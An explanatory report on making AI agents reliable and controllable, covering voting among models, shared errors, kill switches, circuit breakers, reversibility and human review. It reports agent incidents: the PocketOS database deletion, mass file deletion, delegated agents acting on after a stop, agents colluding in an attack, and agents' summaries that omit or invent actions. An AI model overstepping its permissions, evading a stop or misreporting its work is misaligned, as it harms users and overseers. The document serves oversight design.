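Cost was long a major objection to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) took advantage of this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the entry check of 200 tests and the million random inputs. Each of 23 models wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 configurations. The models ran in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

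Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry check. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. The programs that passed compare well with the students' programs, with 27 of the 48 making no error in a million tests.

The remaining programs tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programming language made little difference. The figure was 419 within each of the Python, Rust and Pascal groups, which suggests that the same inputs caused failures in all three languages. Using a different agent system helped only slightly. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

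Most of the faulty programs had the same error in geometry. Two of the 15 launch conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost in a line, and a circle of radius 1 contains them all. The circle through all three has a radius of about 5, so a program with this error reports that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

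Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the specification did not define how to measure an angle. The circle error looks more like an ordinary mistake that clearer instructions might not have prevented, since the condition only tests whether the points fit.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. Voting reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs by a factor of about three, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The paper does not give a figure for programs that fail independently, but the formula 3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.000387, gives 0.45 failures per million for a group, a reduction by a factor of more than 800.

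Even the factor of three is due largely to a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. At most 429 of those inputs also made another program fail, so any two partners would outvote the bad program on the remaining 10,040 or more. Those inputs account for at least four-fifths of the fall from 387 to 131. Voting works well against such an outlier, but it did little about the circle error. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty program by itself.

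A randomly chosen group had a 68% chance of making no error in the million tests, compared with 56% for a single program. An operator who could run those tests against a reliable reference would not need the vote and could simply use one of the 27 programs that never failed. Voting is more useful when nobody has the right answers in advance, as is usually the case with an agent that repairs servers.

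The experiment used one specification, and each configuration wrote the program once. The problem has also been in circulation for forty years, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions. This could make their programs better and more alike than they would be on a new problem.

### Shared errors in language models' answers

Several copies of one language model might correct each other, because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. A faulty program, by contrast, repeats its error every time it gets the same input. The copies did correct each other in MAKER's Towers of Hanoi test, where most errors were random.

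Copies of the same model mostly made similar mistakes when *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked them for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models and averaged the estimates of up to 30 copies of each. If the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, averaging 30 estimates would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. The median reduction was only 1.7%, because the copies were mostly wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount on a given question. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimators. Making the sampling more random changed the error of the averaged estimate by about 1% at most.

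Discussion made the copies agree more without making them much more accurate. After three rounds in teams of five, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93%, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. An operator who took the growing agreement as a sign of certainty would be badly misled. The models in this study were small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the models a hospital or grid operator would choose.

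Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since examiners write some wrong options to be tempting. Whatever the reason, a popular wrong answer can win a vote among models.

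Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company. Operators will naturally want every agent in a vote to be accurate, but such agents are more likely to share errors. Shared errors also make it less reliable to have one agent check another's work. In the same study, models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

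In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models that answered most alike were similar in ability, but not necessarily from the same company.

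Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the 15 models' average of 74.6%, and it beat 11 of them. It would be a sensible choice for someone who did not know which model was best. However, a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so shared errors prevented most of the possible gain.

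There is a limit to what more models can add. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe each model's performance on a yes-or-no question as a mixture of a difficulty that all the models share and noise of its own. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, measures the weight of the shared part. If every model has error rate e, then even infinitely many of them, combined in the best possible way, are wrong with probability

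Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On medical questions, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. Applied to the hospital's error rate of 2%, the formula gives a minimum of about 11 wrong repairs a year for ρ = 0.8 and about 2 for ρ = 0.5. Repairs are not yes-or-no questions, so these are only illustrations, but they suggest that the choice of models matters much more than their number.

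Turkmen and colleagues also tested ways of choosing which models to combine. Choosing the most accurate models picked four from OpenAI in a row and gave an error rate of 17.0% at best on the medical questions. A method that weighed accuracy against shared errors picked two OpenAI models and one each from Qwen, Moonshot AI and Google, and reached 16.3%. A third method avoided overlap between models so aggressively that it picked weak ones and did worse than either. Choosing well reduced errors only slightly, and in one of the runs the best model alone had an error rate of 16.9%.

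### Which differences help

Replacing one strong model with another from a different company is the easiest change, and the evidence above suggests that it helps modestly with wrong answers. It helps more with outages, because a second company's servers are less likely to be down at the same time. The evidence for giving agents different instructions is weaker. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent its own method for breaking down the problem, the error fell by 4.6%, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested.

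Adding another model does not help if all the agents lack the same fact. Several of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark asked about a document that the models had not received, or about a court ruling too recent for their training data. Supplying the document would have helped where adding a sixteenth model would not. Three hospital agents that read the same log might all blame the wrong server if the log's clock is off by an hour. A program that opens a test patient's record from a ward computer every minute does not use the log, so its results can contradict the agents' conclusion. Physical systems have the same weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

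The backup that differs most from an AI agent may be one without AI. Suppose the hospital adds a fixed script that can repair only half of the faults, is available 99% of the time, and depends on neither the model provider nor the agents' servers. The two agents with β = 0.1 are both down for 9.5 hours a year. The script covers half of the faults during that time, so the remaining risk is equivalent to about 4.8 hours a year without any cover. Adding a third agent of the same kind instead would leave 8.8 hours. The script reduces the risk more because it fails for different reasons than the agents do, provided that someone has checked this.

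Two different systems can also be useful without a vote. In the 1980s, the Swedish railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs. If the results differed, the signals turned red, and nobody had to know which program was wrong. This arrangement catches every error except those in which both programs give the same wrong result, but it only works if the controlled system has a state in which it is safe to wait.

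An operator can estimate shared errors by giving both agents the same past or simulated incidents. If each agent is wrong on 40 of 2,000 incidents and their errors are independent, the expected number of incidents on which both are wrong is 0.8. Finding 12 would put β at about 0.3. Finding none would be encouraging but would not prove independence, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 shared errors per 1,000 incidents, nearly four times the rate expected under independence. Independence is harder to test when the required reliability is higher. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separate software versions fail independently.

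### How redundancy can backfire

So far, adding agents has usually, at worst, helped less than expected. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked whether redundancy can make a system worse. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that this could reduce security through common-mode errors, guards relying on each other, and managers taking greater risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of these three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepting that numbers need careful thought but noting that such arguments do not rule out a substantial benefit from more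 guards.

The common-mode danger with guards is that each new one might be working for the attackers. Agents pose a similar problem if each can act alone. Three agents with full access to the servers have three sets of credentials that someone could steal, and any of them can issue a wrong command. One copy can also undo the work of another, as happened with the three DNS programs at AWS. The danger is much smaller when the agents only propose repairs and a single, simple program carries out the one that wins the vote.

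Reliance on others can cancel the benefit of a second check. If one careful person misses 10% of errors, two who work independently should together miss only 1%. But suppose the first person is less careful because a colleague will check the work, and misses 20%. The second trusts the first and misses 60% of the remaining errors. Together they miss 12%, more than one careful person working alone.

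A second check can also fail when both people are careful, if the second person hears the first one's answer beforehand. Suppose two nurses are checking a medicine dose. If the first calculates the dose and tells the second the result, the second may confirm it even if it is wrong. The second nurse is more likely to catch a mistake by calculating the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer.

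The same precaution makes sense for agents. An operator should give the second agent the original logs and ask for its own diagnosis before showing it the first agent's.

Greater risk-taking has a precedent in N-version programming. Knight and Leveson report that some advocates thought voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. The hospital could make the same mistake by replacing its one agent, which is wrong 2% of the time, with three cheaper ones that are wrong 5% of the time. If the three erred independently, their vote would cause about 7 wrong repairs a year instead of 20. If a third of their errors were shared, the vote would cause about 20, and the hospital would have paid for two more agents without any improvement. It would be even worse off if it trusted the figure of 7 and also let the agents switch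 the main database without an engineer's approval.

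## How can an agent be stopped safely and its actions undone?

Voting does little against a mistake that all the agents share, so an operator also needs ways to stop an agent and reverse its actions. The simplest automatic stops, which predate language models, respond to something easy to measure, such as elapsed time or the number of actions, and don't depend on judging whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

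### Timers, limits and circuit breakers

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs down to zero unless a program resets it. At zero, it restarts the program or cuts off its access. If the software around the hospital agent resets the counter every ten seconds, the watchdog will miss wrong repairs, just as a heartbeat check does. A better watchdog starts when the agent starts work on a fault and stops only when an independent health check passes. If the check hasn't passed within five minutes, the watchdog withdraws the agent's permissions and calls the engineer. It should run on separate hardware, since a crash that freezes the agent could otherwise freeze the watchdog too.

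A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. One common design gives the agent a small stock of credits that refills slowly. Suppose the hospital agent can hold three credits, uses one for each restart and gains one every ten minutes. Then it can restart at most four servers during the 15 minutes for which the wards can rely on their read-only copy. The hospital has fewer than three faults on an average day, so the agent would rarely reach the limit. But if a power dip knocked out 20 servers at once, the agent would run out of credits after three restarts and need an engineer when speed mattered most.

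A rate limit has to count effects, such as deleted files, rather than commands. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A limit of 100 files a minute would have kept the loss to about 170. A limit of 100 commands a minute might not have reduced the loss at all, since one command can delete a whole folder. Payments need a cap on the total amount as well as on the number of transfers, and several agents working together need a shared cap. An operator can enforce all these limits at a gateway that handles every agent's requests. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* quotes a security engineer who would also use such a gateway to look for spikes in requests and unusually large data transfers.

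While a circuit breaker is closed, it lets actions through and counts how many fail. Once failures pass a threshold, it opens and blocks further actions. After a waiting period it becomes half-open and lets a few trial actions through. If they succeed, it closes again, and if they fail, it reopens. Malik applies a similar principle by lowering an agent's autonomy for a category of incident when failures accumulate in it.

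Suppose the hospital's breaker opens when three of the last ten repairs have failed their health checks. At the agent's normal error rate of 2%, the chance of at least three failures in any ten repairs is only 0.09%. If a bad update raised the error rate to 50%, the chance would be about 95%. However, ten repairs take more than three days at the hospital's usual pace, and even at the higher error rate the third failure would come after about two days on average. The hospital therefore needs a second trigger that opens the breaker as soon as a single repair takes the records offline.

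### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with large-scale circuit breakers. American exchanges introduced them in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Trading resumes with an auction that collects orders and matches them at a single opening price instead of one by one.

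Even a very short pause can help. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic mechanism paused trading in a major stock-index futures contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to rise.

Halts can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts at market falls of 5% and 7% and abandoned them within a week. On 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and many observers blamed traders who had rushed to sell before the second halt locked them in. US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts on individual shares and funds on 24 August 2015, and traders could not value some funds properly while the shares those funds held were halted.

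Operators of several agents could run into the same problem. Suppose one hospital agent moves work off a faulty server and another then restarts the server. If a breaker stops only the first agent, the second may restart servers that still have live work on them, so the breaker has to stop both.

### Handing control to something simpler

Runtime assurance replaces a misbehaving controller while the system is still running. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. The complex controller runs until the system is about to leave a safe region, at which point a monitor hands control to the simple one. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new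 and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the proven control laws of the older 747.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to recover. The safety margin is the fastest possible rate of damage multiplied by the time the monitor needs to detect a problem and take control. Say the hospital's records service needs at least 30 of its 40 servers, and a malfunctioning agent could take down one every 20 seconds. The simple controller could be a fixed script that restarts servers in a set order. The monitor counts the working servers once a minute and needs another 20 seconds to withdraw the agent's permissions. The agent could take down four servers in those 80 seconds, so the monitor must step in whenever it counts fewer than 34. If a rate limit allowed the agent to touch only one server every five minutes, the margin would shrink to one server, and the agent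 could keep working with as few as 31 servers running.

This approach works only if the monitor can measure what makes the system safe. Suppose the agent moves the records service to a server with yesterday's data. All 40 servers are running, so the monitor does not react, but doctors are reading out-of-date drug doses. A simple controller also cannot recover data that the agent has deleted, so the system has to check a deletion before it happens.

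### Why stopping an agent does not cancel its actions

If an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, shutting down the agent does not recall the payment. Gulf News uses this example to argue that staff must find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. The same applies to a queued server restart or an email scheduled for the next morning.

Agents can also delegate work. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator withdraws an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the withdrawal, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated part of the job, keeps issuing changes through another service. The table lists what keeps running after each way of stopping an agent.

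| What the operator does | What this stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the agent's process | New decisions by that agent | Its sub-agents, and commands it has already sent |
| Cuts the connection to the model | New decisions by every agent on that connection | Scripts that the agents have already started |
| Blocks the agent's network access | New commands to other systems | Jobs already running on those systems |
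| Revokes its credentials | New requests that use them | Open sessions, if a system checks credentials only at login |
| Cancels jobs in the receiving systems | Work still in the queue | The effects of completed work |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed some of these gaps in interim advice on autonomous agents, published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as ending its process. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity. Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026) explains that this lets an operator shut out one agent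 without disabling every program that would otherwise share its password.

The NCSC's advice to use credentials with the shortest workable lifetime is especially useful for stopping an agent. A network fault can keep a stop command from reaching the systems the agent uses, but a five-minute credential expires without any command if the operator stops renewing it. However, five minutes would still be a third of the time available at the hospital. The NCSC also suggests that, where possible, a separate proxy should add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The operator can then block new requests at once by closing the proxy.

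The NCSC also wants operators to keep tamper-proof logs of the agent's actions. Operators need these logs to find actions that were already under way when the agent was stopped. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because it may omit an action or describe one that never happened.

An abrupt stop can do damage too. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, ending its process may leave some records on the old server and some on the new one. It is usually better to block new actions, allow perhaps 30 seconds for the current step to finish, and then cut all access. If the current step is causing the damage, the operator should cut access immediately.

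Eurasia Review reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation, and within an hour had ended the runs and isolated the machines. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This default is sensible because the pause takes effect even if nobody can work out what is happening. But both times are longer than the 15 minutes at the hospital, where the agent would have to be paused before anyone investigated.

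Restarting an agent too early can set off the remaining commands or repeat the original mistake. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism all work before they restart an agent. They should also have a shutdown policy for periods when monitoring has failed, because an agent could otherwise keep running with nobody able to see what it was doing.

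### Stand-down drills

An operator can find these gaps in advance by running stand-down drills. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines these as tests of whether an agent that has been told to stop has lost access to its systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access until they pass, and that agents that will work as a team must be tested together. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were meant to work separately but had been exchanging messages, so testing them individually could have missed what they did together.

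Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* sets out a test procedure for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including an unsent message to a contractor and a queued customer account update. Halfway through, the operator withdraws permission. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

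The useful results of a stop drill are the time from the stop order to the agent's last action and the number of actions completed after the order. One successful drill proves little about reliability. After ten successes in a row, the stop mechanism could still fail up to 26% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 successes in a row to lower that limit to 5%. A simple stop mechanism is easier to test this often, and automated drills after every software update would reach 59 sooner than an annual exercise.

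### The PocketOS deletion

All these mechanisms need time to work, and an irreversible action may not leave any. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The two accounts of the event come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, and each side had an interest in how readers divided the blame.

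The two agree on the central facts. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, the storage unit that held the database. It used an access token that was stored on the user's computer and valid for the customer's entire account. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway's website, where people manage their projects, already delayed the same action by 48 hours.

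Several well-known details are Crane's claims. He wrote in a post on 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon and taken nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes him as saying the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it was doing a routine task in a test environment. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) adds his claim that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses. He also complained that Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

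The accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane claimed that Railway stored them in the same volume as the database, so the command destroyed both. Abdelwahab writes that the command also triggered a deletion of the backups, which made them "look unavailable" on Railway's website, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. A usable copy must have survived, since Railway recovered the data, but PocketOS had no way to reach it.

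According to Crane, customers were arriving on Saturday morning at rental lots that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old full backup, and its staff helped customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing reports that recovery took two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data.

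Crane also published an apology in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The apology is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can plausibly explain an action without a reliable record of what led to it. The command and the permissions are better evidence, and they suggest remedies that do not depend on the agent's behaviour.

A token limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. A rate limit on commands, a watchdog or a circuit breaker would not have prevented it, because there was only one command and no earlier failure to count. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, now delays the deletion of backups too, and has promised to make the choice of token clearer.

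Abdelwahab's assurance that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong if it covers every way of losing a database. An agent with access to the database could still erase every row without deleting the volume, so a delay on deleting volumes would not help.

### Ways to make actions reversible

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC wrote with agencies in other countries, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Information Security Buzz reports that the NCSC also urged companies to prioritize resilience and reversibility over efficiency. Some agents in cloud and mobile networks already handle tasks outside these limits, which makes resilience and reversibility more important.

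A staged change does nothing until someone applies it. On Railway's website, for example, a user can add a service, alter a setting and remove a database, then review all three changes together before any takes effect. Staging lets an agent prepare changes without carrying them out, but this protection disappears if the agent can also approve them.

Delayed deletion keeps data for a set period after the delete command. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the PocketOS incident, describes how Railway does this. The system marks the volume with a future deletion time, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels within 48 hours, the system removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it deletes the data permanently. If the process fails, the system removes the mark, which preserves the data, and reports the error.

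By contrast, another part of the published code deleted the volume immediately if a deletion request lacked the user's name or the change number. A fail-safe design would have waited when this information was missing. Abdelwahab does not link this part of the code to the PocketOS deletion.

The delay also has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, a volume deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday is permanently erased at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Customers noticed the PocketOS deletion, which happened on a Friday afternoon, by the next morning, but the loss of a rarely used archive may go unnoticed for weeks. Delayed deletion protects the data but does not necessarily keep the service running in the meantime.

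Some actions cannot be undone directly, but a second action, which engineers call a compensating transaction, can offset them. For example, a refund compensates for a wrong payment. For longer jobs, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987, in which every step has a compensating step prepared in advance. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

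Suppose the hospital agent moves the records service in three steps: it copies the data to a new server, directs the wards there, and erases the old server. If the new server turns out to be faulty after the second step, the system copies back anything doctors have entered since the switch, directs the wards to the old server, and deletes the new copy. Without copying those entries back, the compensation would lose data. Erasing the old server can't be undone, so it should come last, preferably a few days after the switch.

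A program separate from the agent should carry out the compensating actions, because the operator may have just stopped the agent for making mistakes. That program needs its own credentials. An operator who revokes every credential in an emergency may leave nothing with permission to repair the damage.

Compensation may also be incomplete. A refund returns the money but not the late fee the customer paid because the account was empty. An agent can send a correction after a wrong email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first one. Only preventing the mistake gives full protection for actions like these.

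Backups are the last resort, and they have to be kept out of the agent's reach, either in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot open or in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. A copy in the same account protects against a broken disk but not against a command run with permissions over the whole account.

The backups also have to work. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts how a human engineer at the software company GitLab deleted files from the main database in 2017, thinking it was a secondary copy. He noticed within a second or two, which was too late. Several of the company's backup systems then turned out to be unusable, and a copy that happened to be six hours old saved most of the data.

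How often to make backups and how long to keep them are separate decisions. If the hospital makes one every hour, a restore loses half an hour of entries on average and an hour at worst. If it keeps each backup for seven days and an agent has been corrupting records unnoticed for ten, every backup contains corrupted records. Restoring a large database can also take hours, so backups protect the hospital's data but do not help it meet the 15-minute limit.

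### When stopping does harm

Aircraft, intensive care units and power grids have to keep working after a failure, so their designers usually have them fall back to a simpler way of operating. Airbus airliners have several flight control computers, which switch to simpler control rules with fewer automatic protections after certain failures. The pilots can still fly the aircraft, but they have to take more care.

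If an agent that adjusts a drug infusion in intensive care fails, it must not switch off the pump, because the patient's blood pressure could collapse within minutes. The pump can instead hold the last rate a doctor approved and sound an alarm. This is safe only while the patient's condition stays roughly the same, so someone must respond to the alarm quickly.

A power grid must match supply to demand every second. If an agent that schedules power stations stops, the stations can follow the last approved schedule while conventional controls correct small differences. If supply still falls too far short, automatic relays cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. Losing power harms those customers, so operators have to decide in advance which ones to disconnect first.

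In automated driving, the least dangerous outcome available is called a minimal risk condition. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the road, this could mean pulling onto the hard shoulder or stopping in the lane. To choose correctly, the car needs accurate information about its situation, which a failing system may not have. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

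The safest arrangement is to keep the essential function independent of the agent. If conventional software runs the power stations and the agent only suggests better schedules, stopping the agent makes operations somewhat less efficient but does not cause a blackout. This arrangement also prepares the operator for a model becoming unavailable for reasons outside its control. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* warns that a mandatory shutdown of a model, which some proposed American laws would allow, could disrupt every company that depends on it.

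People need a way to resume work that an agent has taken over from them. AWS recommends starting with a list of every critical process that depends on agents, ranked by the effect of losing them. The manual procedure for each process should include the necessary credentials, the names of main and backup contacts, the expected completion time and the conditions for returning to automatic operation. More than one or two people must be able to carry it out, and they need regular practice because skills fade when an agent does the work every day.

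The first item to check is the expected time. At night, the hospital's engineer arrives too late, so the night procedure must be one that staff already on the wards can carry out. For example, nurses could print each patient's drug chart at the start of the shift and write down every dose as they give it. If the records went offline, they would have an up-to-date chart at the bedside, and the engineer would have more time for the repair.

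## At which points should a person be able to intervene?

A person can intervene in an agent's work at five points: when it has made a plan, before it carries out an individual action, when something crosses a threshold, while it is working, and after it has finished. The person sees something different at each point, so an operator usually needs several.

### What a person can see at each point

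Suppose the hospital agent plans to move the records service to server 12, restart server 7 and then move the service back. An engineer who reviews this plan can see its aim and the order of the steps, and can reject a bad approach before the agent acts. But the plan depends on the information the agent had when it wrote it. If server 12 is full, the agent will need a new plan, which the engineer has not approved.

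Approving each action separately lets the engineer check the exact command and notice if it targets the wrong server. The approval request must show the command itself, because an engineer who sees only the agent's summary cannot check what will run. It is harder to see how the actions fit together. Restarting any one of four servers may be harmless, but restarting all four at once could take the records offline.

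With escalation, a person sees only the cases that meet a set condition, and nobody reviews the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Separate software can check the last two conditions, so they still apply when the agent overestimates its chance of success.

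Live monitoring lets a person see actions and their effects together, including combinations that no single request would reveal. However, the person sees each action only after it has begun, so they can at most limit the damage, and only if they notice in time.

Reviewing the work afterwards gives the engineer the fullest view, showing whether a fault came back and revealing patterns across many repairs, such as an agent that keeps attributing faults to the same server. By then it is too late to prevent mistakes, but the engineer can reverse some of them and tighten the agent's permissions. The review should include a random sample of repairs that passed their health checks, because some of those will also be wrong.

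### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the probability that a person catches the mistake, and c the cost of the review and the delay. The agent should ask a person when

p × L × d > c.

Restarting a server is reversible. The hospital agent is wrong 2% of the time. If a wrong restart costs $300 in disruption and the engineer catches 70% of mistakes, asking the engineer first saves an average of 0.02 × $300 × 0.7 = $4.20. If the review takes up $8 of the engineer's time, the agent should restart the server without asking, even if the delay costs nothing.

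Restoring the records from a backup is irreversible because it overwrites newer entries. If a wrong restore costs $500,000 and the other figures stay the same, asking a person first saves $7,000 on average. During the day, the review and the delay might cost $500, so the agent should ask.

If the records are already offline at night, waiting for the engineer would exceed the 15-minute limit. If exceeding it costs $20,000, the rule favours restoring the records without asking, which few hospitals would accept.

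The hospital can avoid this choice by planning ahead. If the nurses have printed drug charts, the delay might cost only $2,000, and asking is worthwhile again. Or a separate program could copy the current records before any restore. A wrong restore could then be undone and might cost $10,000. Asking would save only $140, so the agent could reasonably act at once.

The rule assumes that reviewers never make a correct action worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule that allows for errors remaining after review. Under that rule, if 2% of the agent's own results are wrong but 3% are wrong after a person has reviewed them, review does harm however large the loss from an error. Human advice can be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal finding that a driverless Waymo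 car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

Whether an agent should ask a person for help also depends heavily on the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a failure or put one question to a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. A wrong repair carries a penalty of 10 units. If the penalty for asking is 3 units, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty is 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. The threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that is bad at diagnosing a failure should still ask, even if a better system could diagnose it easily.

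An agent that lacks information can often look for it before asking. In the model from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask, and sometimes to keep searching while waiting for the answer. The hospital agent could keep reading logs while it waits for the engineer, since reading them changes nothing.

Unreviewed mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple conceptual model. Without the effect, the best policy is to review either every action of a given kind or none, but including it can make some review worthwhile even for low-stakes actions. In one example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, even though the expected harm per action is only a third of the cost of a review.

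### How waiting times grow

These calculations treat the delay as a fixed cost, but it depends on how many other requests are waiting. Suppose one engineer at a regional centre answers requests from the agents of many hospitals. Reviews take five minutes on average, so the engineer can complete μ = 12 an hour. If λ requests arrive per hour at random times, and review times also vary randomly, the standard formula for the average wait before a review begins is

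λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

The last column of the table counts both the wait and the review itself.

| Requests per hour | Time the engineer is busy | Average wait before review | Answers that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 22% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 47% |
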